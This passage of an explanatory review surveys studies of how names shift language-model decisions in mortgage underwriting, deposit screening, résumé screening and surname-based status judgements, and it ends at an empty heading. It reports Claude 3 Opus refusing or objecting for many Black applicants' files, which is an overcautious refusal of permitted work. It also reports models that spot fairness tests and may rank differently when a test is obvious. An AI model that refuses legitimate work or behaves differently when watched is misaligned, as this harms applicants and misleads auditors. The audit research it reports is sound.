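*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as mortgage underwriters. The study used 1,000 real American applications from 2022, with details such as income, debt and property value. It included six versions of each application, combining two races with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). The models had to say whether to approve each loan and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

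In the main experiment, the application stated the applicant's race. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants with identical finances, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for the Black applicants. The economists then replaced the stated race with a name, using only names that more than 80% of people in a survey by Crabtree and colleagues had perceived as Black or as White. In another version, they gave only a city, using the cities with the largest and smallest Black share of the population in each state.

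| What the application revealed | Approval gap (points) | Interest-rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Race, with an instruction to use no bias | none detected | 0.14 |
| A Black or White name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| A city with many or few Black residents | not significant | 0.06 |

A name thus affected decisions between about a seventh and a third as much as stating race did. On a loan of $334,000, the average in the data, an interest rate 0.10 percentage points higher costs about $20 more a month, or more than $7,000 over 30 years.

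The name effect was probably smaller than the race effect because a race field in a loan application draws the model's attention to race in a way that a name doesn't. Failure to recognise the names probably isn't enough to explain the gap. In Dasanaike's test, the slightly later GPT-4o recognised 72% of Black voters in Florida as Black from their names and counties, and those voters had ordinary names, not names chosen to be distinctive. If GPT-4 Turbo had recognised names about as well and treated a recognised name like a stated race, the name effect should have been more than half as large as the race effect.

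The gaps were largest for the riskiest applicants. With race stated, the approval gap grew to 13.3 points and the interest-rate gap to 0.47 for applicants with a credit score of about 654. The name effect was also largest at low scores. Similarly, the gap in mortgage officers' replies almost disappeared for men with good credit.

Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all suggested higher rates for applicants described as Black. They differed on approvals, and one of Meta's models approved everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of the Black applicants, compared with nearly all the White ones, and its responses often included objections to the mention of race in the application. An applicant whose file the software doesn't process could be worse off than one who gets a slightly higher rate.

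Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60%. Telling it to comply with fair-lending law cut the approval gap by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%. Bowen and colleagues tested these instructions only on applications that stated race. The instructions may not work as well on names, because a model can't easily exclude a factor it hasn't explicitly identified. Bowen and colleagues also chose the models in April 2024, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about the models that lenders could use now.

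To test whether the higher rates reflected risk, Bowen and colleagues checked who had fallen behind on payments among 1,000 loans that real lenders made in 2022. They found no significant difference between Black and White borrowers, though a sample of this size could miss a modest one. Without race in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates that averaged 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers, but differences in credit risk accounted for most of this gap. When the prompt stated the borrower's true race, the gap rose to 0.68 points, and a significant part of it remained after adjusting for credit risk. Neither the borrowers' finances nor their payment records supported this added penalty.

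### Deposits from people with non-English names

Lenders are more likely to use a language model as an assistant than to let it decide. Researchers at Columbia University and Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company, built *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of such assistants based on questions that loan officers had asked a working chatbot. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that a name could affect which deposits a model picked out of a bank statement.

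To test whether a sender's name affects how AI models judge a deposit, researchers added a deposit to an invented bank statement, changed only the sender's name, and asked the models which deposits "could be of foreign origin". In the first version of the study, three models flagged 13.3% of deposits from senders with English names and 77.0% of those from senders with Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names. In a revised version with seven models, the figures were 15.7% and 74.0%.

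Much of the difference comes from the alphabet. The researchers wrote the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in their own scripts, then repeated the test with the same names in Latin letters. These are the averages for the seven models:

| Sender's name | Flagged in its usual script | Flagged in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16% | |
| French | 43% | |
| Spanish | 50% | |
| Hindi | 93% | 39% |
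| Arabic | 93% | 43% |
| Chinese | 91% | 77% |

American bank statements normally print names in Latin letters, so the fairer comparison is between 16% for English names and about 50% for other names in Latin letters. The models differed greatly. GPT-5.5 flagged 70% of the names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script but none of the names in Latin letters, whatever their origin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 40% of the English names and at least 90% of all the others. Each figure for a single model and language is based on only ten names, so small differences mean little.

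Nothing else about the deposit suggested that it came from abroad. The models were using the sender's name as a proxy for the sender's location, which is a poor guide in a country with tens of millions of Spanish speakers. The wording of the question may have contributed, since almost any deposit "could" be foreign. When Toles and colleagues made each model rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and kept only the deposits it rated 5, the average gap between English and other names fell from 58 to 33 points, and for GPT-5.5 it disappeared.

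The name in this test belongs to whoever sent the money, not to the applicant. An applicant called Smith could have trouble because a mother-in-law called García helped with the deposit on the house. The likely result is delay, because according to The Close's *New Mortgage AI Test Finds Errors, Raising Questions for Agents and Lenders* (2026), a wrongly flagged document could lead to extra questions or a manual review. The test did not measure whether anyone would be refused a loan or charged more for it.

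## Language models that screen résumés: what changes when the name changes

When a language model screens résumés, changing the name usually makes little difference on average. Where recent models show a gap, it mostly favours women and people with Black-associated names, whereas field experiments have found that American employers favour White-associated names. But some audits still find that models favour White-associated names, and the average gap can be near zero even when changing the name alters many individual decisions.

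### The first audits

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reported the best-known early result, that language models favor résumés with White men's names. Wilson and Caliskan used three models as search engines instead of asking them about applicants. Each model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. They converted 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations this way, then selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description. They varied only the first name on each résumé and kept the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American.

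The researchers ran a separate test for each model and occupation. The models favored White-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. They favored men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), a later summary, adds that the models never favored Black men's names over White men's. These are percentages of tests, so they show how consistent the preference was but not how many applicants it would affect.

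Wilson and Caliskan also chose White names that were about five and a half times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to mirror the American population. When they matched the names' frequencies differently, the race favored in most tests could change. The result may therefore partly reflect how common the names were, as with Kaiser and König in Germany, though an applicant with a rare name is at a disadvantage either way. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased results by 22.2%.

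Other early audits differed on which groups were at a disadvantage. Wilson and Caliskan describe a test in which Bloomberg reporters had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank résumés, and found at least one group at a disadvantage in every occupation except retail. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an audit with 42 prompt templates in which Black women received the least favourable advice. But Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

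Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested eight models on real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They took 801 files, each containing a résumé and a transcript of interview answers, and made eight versions of each to cover four ethnic groups and both sexes. They changed pronouns as well as names. The models, scoring each version from 1 to 5, rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. A later version of the audit with 11 models, summarised by Knowledge at Wharton, had similar results.

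### The same question for old and new models

To test whether newer models treat names differently from older ones, Gao and colleagues asked the same question of 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model answered "yes" or "no" for both candidates in 24,024 matched pairs, one with a Black-associated name and one with a White-associated name.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. The statistical test uses only the other 1,396, because identical answers don't show which name the model favoured. In 953 of these, only the White-named candidate got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black-named candidate did. If the names made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so about 698 would favour the White-named candidate, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual number is more than 13 standard deviations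 higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference between the two counts is 510, which is a callback gap of 2.12 percentage points across all 24,024 pairs.

The table shows the results for eight of the models. A positive gap favours White-associated names.

| Model | Candidates approved | Pairs where only the White name got through | Pairs where only the Black name got through | Gap (points) |
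|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

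Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Gao and colleagues tested 12 of the later models on gender, and ten favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.80 points, but showed no clear difference between Black and White names.

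GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is almost the same size as the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues found among large American companies, but this is probably a coincidence. Those companies contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91%. The gap is easier to see in the model's rejection rates, which were about 8% for White-named candidates and 10% for Black-named ones.

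There is good evidence that recent models don't share this preference, at least for this prompt. The evidence about the older generation is much weaker, because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5. In the Texas audit of eight models, GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities. The two teams may have used different releases, but it's risky to conclude that models from 2023 generally preferred White men.

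Other recent audits have mostly found the same newer pattern of bias in favour of women and minorities. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases in six models across three tasks, including hiring. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese names and found that four of five models scored women significantly higher than equally qualified men.

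### Does post-training explain the change?

Gao and colleagues think post-training may have moved models from reproducing the bias in their training text to favouring minorities, and later towards neutrality. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the Texas audit, Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training. Neither team could test this, because they had access only to finished models.

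Bone and colleagues compared ten open models before and after post-training. They showed each model a vacancy and two invented candidates and asked which one to interview. One candidate appeared in eight versions, with a name that suggested a Black or White man or woman and a graduation year that implied an age under 35 or over 45. Each version faced the same rival 20 times and was listed first in ten of them.

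On average, post-training made the models 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to choose Black and female candidates. Almost all of the shift towards Black candidates came from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Before post-training, they were 7.1 and 6.5 points less likely to choose a candidate with a Black name, and afterwards the difference was close to zero. Five of the other eight models already slightly favoured Black names before post-training.

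So post-training can remove a penalty for Black names, but some of the models' preference for those names must come from the original training text. That text might include discussions of discrimination or the output of earlier chatbots, but Bone and colleagues didn't test where the preference came from.

### Candidates whom nearly every model rejects

In the same experiment, Bone and colleagues measured how often the models agreed in rejecting a candidate. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The share of excluded candidates rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after.

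Some exclusion is inevitable when two candidates compete. If each model chose at random, about 1% of candidates would lose under nine or more models. If the models always agreed, about 50% would, because one of the two has to lose. The post-trained models therefore agreed far more often than they would by chance, but still far from always. An excluded candidate has lost to only one rival, and might beat a weaker one in another comparison.

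Most of the extra agreement between models after post-training had nothing to do with names. With demographic details averaged out, the correlation between two models' decisions rose by an average of 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. How well a candidate's job titles, skills and degree matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in decisions before post-training and 16.5% afterwards. Race, gender and age together explained about 1.5% both times.

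Age caused most of the inequality that remained. After post-training, the average exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training made the models 3.6 points less likely to choose an older candidate, with declines in eight of the ten. The models inferred age from the graduation year, so removing names would not have helped.

Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% after it. The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of their rates fell from almost three to less than two.

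### Choosing between two people

Employers often compare candidates directly. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people for 12 desirable outcomes, such as a promotion, a university place or a mortgage. Rozado presented each pair of documents twice, swapping the names and labels the second time, so that both groups had the same documents overall.

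The models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions when the documents stated each person's gender, and in 54.1% when only the names indicated it. They chose White candidates very slightly less often when the documents stated ethnicity, but ethnicity made no detectable difference when only the names indicated it.

Rozado also tested 12 situations where being chosen is bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. The models had favoured women for promotions and mortgages. If they favoured women in general, they should have picked men much more often for these bad outcomes, but they picked men only 51.3% of the time.

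Being listed first mattered at least as much as gender. In the gender experiment, the models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time when the outcome was desirable. An employer can avoid this effect by presenting every pair in both orders, as Bone and colleagues did.

These experiments can't show whether the models chose well. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better. They started with a résumé that had exactly the qualifications a real job advertisement required. They made better versions by adding one to three of the advertisement's preferred qualifications, and worse versions by removing one to three of the required ones. They let nine models pick either candidate or decline to choose.

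When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so in 83% to 90% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50% to 59%. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were right at least 98% of the time. For most models, nearly all mistakes were refusals to choose. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points on average when Castleman and colleagues used real résumés from an online forum.

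When two candidates were equally qualified, the right answer was to decline to choose between them. On software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 99% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. When the models had to choose, they generally picked White men least often, although GPT-5's choices were nearly even. The disparities shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German.

When one candidate was better, the models were about equally likely to overrate the weaker one regardless of that person's race or gender. Names seem to matter mainly in close decisions, but these may be common, since Castleman and colleagues suspect that many applicants for competitive jobs have similar qualifications.

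### Summaries that a recruiter reads instead

*Bias in the Tails* had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, with each résumé submitted under eight names. Every summary had three factual sentences and a fourth explaining how the applicant suited the job.

The factual sentences in the summaries changed little when the name changed. The final sentence usually changed little too, but the three open models occasionally changed it a lot. In one summary for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". When the same résumé had a Black man's name, Llama listed "staff management" among the applicant's strengths. Only the second wording presents the applicant as someone who has already managed staff.

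The researchers then had two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, score the applicants' fit from 1 to 10, using summaries that Gemma had written. The table shows how often a résumé's highest and lowest scores across the eight names differed by at least two points.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the summary's final sentence | 14.0% | 20.6% |
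| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges read the résumés. These differences almost vanished when the judges read only the final sentence, but individual scores became much less stable. An audit that compared group averages would therefore have made scoring from the final sentence look fairer than scoring from the résumé.

Much of this instability would occur even if the name stayed the same. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the tone of the summary's final sentence, the tone also changed greatly when the model wrote the summary again under the same name. Employers can check for this by running each résumé twice and having a person read the ones where the results differ.

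### Why the audits disagree

The table compares the main audits. They differ in several ways at once, so no single difference explains the results.

| Audit | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked résumés by similarity to a job description | White names ahead in 85.1% of tests |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Scored full applications from 1 to 5 | Women and minorities moderately ahead |
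| Gao and colleagues | Said yes or no to one candidate | White names ahead by 2.12 points in the oldest model; later, no gap or Black names ahead by up to 3.01 |
| Bone and colleagues | Chose between two candidates | After post-training, no racial gap or Black names ahead by up to about 5 points |
| Rozado | Chose between two people | Women chosen 54.1% of the time from names alone; no ethnic gap |
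| Castleman and colleagues | Chose between two résumés | White men generally chosen least when equally qualified |

The age of the model matters, but it isn't the whole explanation, because two studies of GPT-3.5 got contradictory results. Gao and colleagues gave the model a short profile for an entry-level job and asked for a yes or no, while Gaebler and colleagues gave it a long teaching application and asked for a score. The length of the file probably isn't the reason, because GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minorities when Gaebler and colleagues removed the interview transcripts. The remaining possible explanations are the type of job, the form of the answer, the choice of names and the exact release of GPT-3.5.

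Ranking by text similarity differs from all the other methods because the model only compares texts, without assessing the applicant. Post-training can teach a chatbot to ignore a name when someone asks whom to hire, but it may do less to stop the name from affecting similarity scores. Wilson and Caliskan's result may therefore still apply to search tools built on language models, even if newer chatbots behave differently.

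An earlier benchmark on charitable aid suggested that the way a model is asked to judge could reverse its bias. Models favoured minorities when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some minorities when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They had five recent models rate, decide on and rank the same files under different names. The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction.

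Their largest effect was again the order of the list. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the data can't establish that the order effect is larger. Candidates with Black names also scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names on a five-point scale in hiring. This difference was too small to remain statistically significant after the correction, and it nearly disappeared when two of the models could reason before answering. Many audits, including the one by Gao and colleagues, turn reasoning off, so they may overstate gaps in systems that use it.

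The setting can matter too. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that adding realistic details, such as information about the company, can reveal gaps that a simple prompt doesn't. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), job advertisements with coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-White candidates, though explicit demographic labels, not names, were the main cause. Gaebler and colleagues found no such effect when they replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

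A difference in scores affects decisions only for applicants near the cutoff. Gaebler and colleagues use GPT-3.5's scores for the unaltered applications to show how much the choice of cutoff can matter. If only candidates with a 5 advanced, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants. If a 4 was enough, White applicants did better, and with a cutoff of 3 the groups were nearly equal. These estimates are imprecise, and the applicants may have differed in qualifications, but an auditor who tried only one cutoff could have reported any of the three results.

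The choice of names also affects the result. Rozado used the 200 most common names for each ethnic group, while Gao and colleagues chose distinctively Black or White names. Common names probably signal ethnicity less strongly, which may be why Rozado found no ethnic gap from names alone. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that one Gemini model marked down an underqualified candidate when the résumé had a name, whether Black, Hispanic or White, which comparing only those groups with each other would not have shown.

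Mistakes in assigning names to applications can also create a gap. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The researchers then noticed that their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications more often. When they compared scores for the same applications, the gap was 0.01 points.

### What an average of zero can hide

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of only 0.14 points, but it treated the two candidates differently in 1,775 pairs. That was more than the 1,396 pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a clear preference. GPT-oss-120b approved one candidate and rejected the other in 2,803 pairs. It approved so few people that in about 60% of the pairs where it approved anyone, it approved only one of the two.

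Some of these differences may be random, because models can give different answers to identical requests even on their most predictable settings. To separate random variation from the effect of the name, an auditor would have to submit each file several times under the same name, as *Bias in the Tails* did. But even if the model favors one name in some cases and another name in others, that is little comfort to an applicant who was rejected while an identical file under a different name got through.

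Opposite effects on different groups can also cancel out. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment by An and colleagues in which leading models scored about 361,000 invented résumés, favouring women but disadvantaging Black men. If a model raised Black women's scores and lowered Black men's by the same amount, comparing all Black names with all White names would show no effect of race.

A model's bias can also vary with the question it is given. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model was more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed the difference in pay.

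Models may behave differently when a test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equally every time. Asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks, and the same explanation, when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They may therefore have ranked the applications equally only because they detected that the rest of the text was identical. When the applications varied in quality, the models mentioned a test of fairness or bias only 2% of the time, so those rankings are better evidence of how names affect them.

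Even then, an audit can miss small effects. To check their method, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They recovered a gap of half a standard deviation almost exactly, but couldn't distinguish one of a tenth of a standard deviation from zero. Their results rule out a hiring penalty as large as the ranking gap in the charity benchmark, but not a lending or triage penalty of that size.

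These audits also test general-purpose models, but many employers buy finished products, such as the Workday software that is now the subject of a class action alleging discrimination. A vendor's instructions, cutoffs and additional training could reduce a gap between names or create one.

The evidence on surnames is indirect. Gao et al. and Bone et al. changed the first name and surname together, while Wilson and Caliskan kept the surname fixed. To learn how much of any gap comes from the surname, an auditor would have to change only the surname.

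## Elite and caste surnames in language model decisions

Two studies have tested how language models treat people from elite families by changing only the surname. In *Algorithmic Inheritance*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues concluded that models judge people with elite surnames to be more intelligent, which improves their chances of a job or a loan. Abdullah X later found that newer models also linked elite Chilean surnames with status, but that most scored applicants with elite and common surnames almost identically. Tests of Indian surnames that indicate caste have produced similarly conflicting results.

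### Six hundred American and Thai surnames

Pataranutaporn and colleagues chose 50 rich, 50 legacy and 50 common surnames from each of two countries, the United States and Thailand. The rich surnames came from Forbes lists of the wealthiest people. The American legacy surnames belong to dynasties in politics, entertainment and business, and the Thai ones to relatives of the royal family or families who received their surname from the crown. The researchers then made a misspelt variant of each of the 300 surnames by swapping letters that look or sound alike, such as replacing "c" with "k", which would turn Carter into Karter. The variants formed a fourth group and brought the total to 600 surnames.

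GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated every surname from 0 to 10 on ten scales. Four covered how powerful, wealthy and intelligent the name's bearer seemed, and how common the name was. The other six were closer to decisions: executive hiring, entry-level hiring, leadership, a political career, admission to an international school and approval of a loan.

The model rated the surnames under four conditions, either alone or with a good, medium or bad profile. Each profile showed whether the person had honours, technical skills, special skills and grades in the top 10%. A good profile had all four, a medium one had only the two kinds of skill, and a bad one had none. With three ratings for each combination, the study collected 72,000 ratings. The study is smaller than that total suggests, because each original group had only 50 surnames per country, and repeated ratings of one surname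 provide little information about others.

Given only a surname, the model rated Thai legacy surnames 0.660 points higher for intelligence than common Thai surnames, and American rich surnames 0.632 points higher than common American ones. Elite surnames also raised perceived wealth and power. Even misspelt versions of elite surnames made people seem wealthier and more intelligent, though they had much less effect on the six decision scales.

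Real elite surnames had smaller and mixed effects on decisions. They tended to help with executive jobs and leadership, but in the United States they lowered ratings for entry-level jobs. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the model treated these people as overqualified. This is a guess, because a surname is not a qualification and the researchers did not ask the model for reasons. The model might equally have learned that wealthy heirs rarely apply for junior jobs.

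Thai surnames had stronger effects than American ones. The researchers point to a Thai law that requires each family to have its own surname, which makes a Thai surname a much better guide to who someone's relatives are. This fits the Catalan records, in which rare surnames carried most of the information. The American groups also overlapped. Walton, Scott, Johnson and Roberts were in both the rich and common groups, while Jackson, Adams, Lee and Carter were in both the legacy and common groups. Because a shared surname has the same score in both groups, the overlap shrinks the American differences, but it affects only four of the 50 surnames in each elite group.

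One of the published American estimates, 0.124, can't be right because it lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of 0.200 to 0.680. The researchers may have meant to print 0.44, the midpoint of that interval. Their project page at MIT summarises the findings without correcting the estimate.

### Does perceived intelligence explain the decisions?

Pataranutaporn and colleagues claim that elite surnames affect decisions mainly by making people seem more intelligent. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which tries to split the effect of a surname into a part that passes through some other variable and a part that doesn't. In simplified form, it uses two regressions:

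intelligence rating = β × (elite surname) + error

decision rating = δ × (intelligence rating) + γ × (elite surname) + error

β is how much an elite surname raises perceived intelligence, and δ is how much the decision rating rises with each point of perceived intelligence. The indirect effect, the part that passes through intelligence, is β × δ. What remains is γ. (The full analysis also includes perceived wealth, power and commonality.)

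For Thai legacy surnames, β is 0.660 and the indirect effect on executive hiring is 0.105. This implies that δ is about 0.16, so a person who seemed one point more intelligent would score about a sixth of a point higher for the executive job. The other indirect effects of Thai legacy surnames were also small on the scale from 0 to 10, ranging from 0.054 points for entry-level hiring to 0.136 for a political career.

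In the American data, an elite surname could make someone seem both wealthier and more intelligent without helping much overall, because the effects of these perceptions partly cancelled out. Perceived intelligence raised these surnames' loan approval ratings by 0.131 points, but perceived wealth lowered their ratings by 0.205 points for entry-level jobs and 0.137 points for a political career.

Surnames with high ratings for intelligence also tend to get high ratings for executive jobs, but the analysis can't establish that perceived intelligence causes the decisions. The model rated each surname on each scale separately, with no memory of its earlier answers, so its intelligence rating can't have directly influenced its hiring rating. Both ratings could reflect how often a surname appears in the training text next to descriptions of successful people.

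Four perceptions, two elite groups and six decisions make 48 possible paths in each country, and chance alone would produce two or three with p-values below 0.05. All 12 published Thai paths run through perceived intelligence and have p-values of 0.018 or less, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, though they are hardly 12 independent findings. The American paths have higher p-values, so the evidence for them is weaker.

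A better experiment would vary perceived intelligence directly, for example by adding an aptitude test score to the file. If surnames affect decisions mainly through perceived intelligence, their effect should mostly disappear when the file includes the score.

### Do credentials remove the effect?

The three conditions with credentials come close to such a test. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude from them that credentials reduce surname bias but don't eliminate it, especially when the credentials are weak.

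In both countries, surnames had less influence on perceived intelligence when the model also saw credentials, and legacy surnames no longer had a significant effect when the profile was good. Part of this could be a ceiling effect. If the model already rates everyone with top grades close to 10, a surname has little room to raise the score.

The evidence that some bias remains is much weaker. It rests partly on Thai legacy surnames with bad profiles, which scored 0.087 points higher for intelligence than common surnames with the same profiles, about an eighth of the effect of the surname alone. The p-value is 0.054 and the confidence interval runs from −0.001 to 0.175, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers compared five sets of surnames (rich, legacy and the three kinds of variant) with common ones, in two countries and with three kinds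 of profile. Among these 30 comparisons, chance would typically produce one or two p-values this low. The researchers call the evidence "suggestive" in the body of the paper but leave that caution out of the abstract.

The figure also measures perceived intelligence rather than a decision. If the earlier link between intelligence and executive hiring still held, 0.087 points of perceived intelligence would add about 0.014 points to the hiring rating, which would matter only if two applicants were otherwise exactly tied.

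Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that an advantage for elite surnames among people with uniformly poor grades means the language model treats those surnames as a sign of innate intelligence, not just of better schooling. Even a solid result would not show this, because four yes-or-no facts are an imperfect guide to ability. In the signal model, an employer with imperfect information gives some weight to the group average, whatever the reason for that average.

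### Chilean surnames and eight newer models

Abdullah X tested what each of eight models associated with a surname and then, separately, whether the surname changed the scores the model gave. The study used ten elite, ten common and ten rare Chilean surnames, and each model answered 1,032 prompts.

To measure how strongly models associate surnames with status, the prompts gave only a surname and told the model to divide 100 probability points between possible backgrounds. One version asked about the prestige of the person's university and another about the type of secondary school. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the high-status options 62.1 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. GPT-5.4 Nano had the smallest difference, 6.0 points, which was the only one that was not statistically significant. All eight models gave the high-status options more points for elite surnames than for rare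 ones, so rarity alone does not explain the gap.

When the models could answer that a surname was not enough information, four of them declined every time. One of the four, GPT-5.4 Mini, had shown a difference of 40.8 points when it had to answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined for every common and rare surname but answered for every elite one, so its refusals alone showed which surnames it linked with status.

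In the decision test, the models scored invented applicants for university places, professional jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four pieces of relevant evidence, and the main prompts stated how much weight to give each. The models scored the same profile with an elite surname and with a common one. Positive numbers in the table indicate an advantage for elite surnames.

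| Model | Status association (points out of 100) | Decision effect (standard deviations) | Passed the test for a negligible decision effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
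| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 | No |

### Testing whether an effect is negligible

An ordinary significance test can't show that an effect is negligible. It checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with an effect of exactly zero, so a small or noisy study may find nothing even when the true effect is large. In an equivalence test, the researcher decides in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. The effect counts as negligible only if the whole 90% confidence interval fits inside that margin.

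Abdullah X set the equivalence margin at 0.10 standard deviations, or about 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 Nano. That model's scores for elite surnames were 1.3 points lower on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6.9 points lower to 4.4 points higher. The model failed the equivalence test because its scores varied too much, not because they clearly differed by surname. GPT-5.4 Mini failed for the same reason. For both models, the data mainly leave open the possibility of a penalty for elite surnames.

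Of the eight models, only Llama 4 Maverick showed signs of favoring elite surnames (p = 0.040). If surnames had no effect on any of the models, there would still be about a 28% chance of at least one p-value that low. The result is worth retesting, but it is not yet good evidence of bias.

Even an effect as small as the margin of 0.10 standard deviations could do harm. If scores follow a bell curve and only the top 10% of applicants get through, raising one group's scores by that much would increase its success rate from 10% to about 11.9%. The effects in the five models that passed were much smaller. The largest, for Qwen 3.7 Max, would increase the rate to about 10.5%.

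Qwen scored profiles lower when they had a surname than when they had none, by 2.7 points for elite surnames and 3.3 points for common ones. This would put applicants with a name at a disadvantage to those without one, but hardly any employer receives both kinds of application.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the decision effect was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, and the decision effects were so close to zero that there was little variation to explain. The individual rows of the table are more useful. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had the two strongest associations, and neither had a measurable decision effect.

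The tasks were artificial, which probably made surnames matter less. A model could almost calculate the right answer from the stated weights, and Gemini's ranking of the profiles had a correlation of 0.996 with the official one. A recruiter reading real résumés has to weigh vague claims with no formula, which leaves more room for a hunch about someone's background. In a smaller set of prompts without the weights, elite surnames still had no significant advantage after correction for the number of tests, but these profiles contained the same tidy evidence.

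Abdullah X also skipped three robustness checks from the original plan. These would have repeated the prompts to see how stable the answers were, moved them to an English-language setting, and run DeepSeek through a different provider. The plan allowed the checks only if spending stayed below $6.75, and the main experiment and repairs had already cost $7.10. The findings therefore apply to a single run of one set of prompts.

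### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

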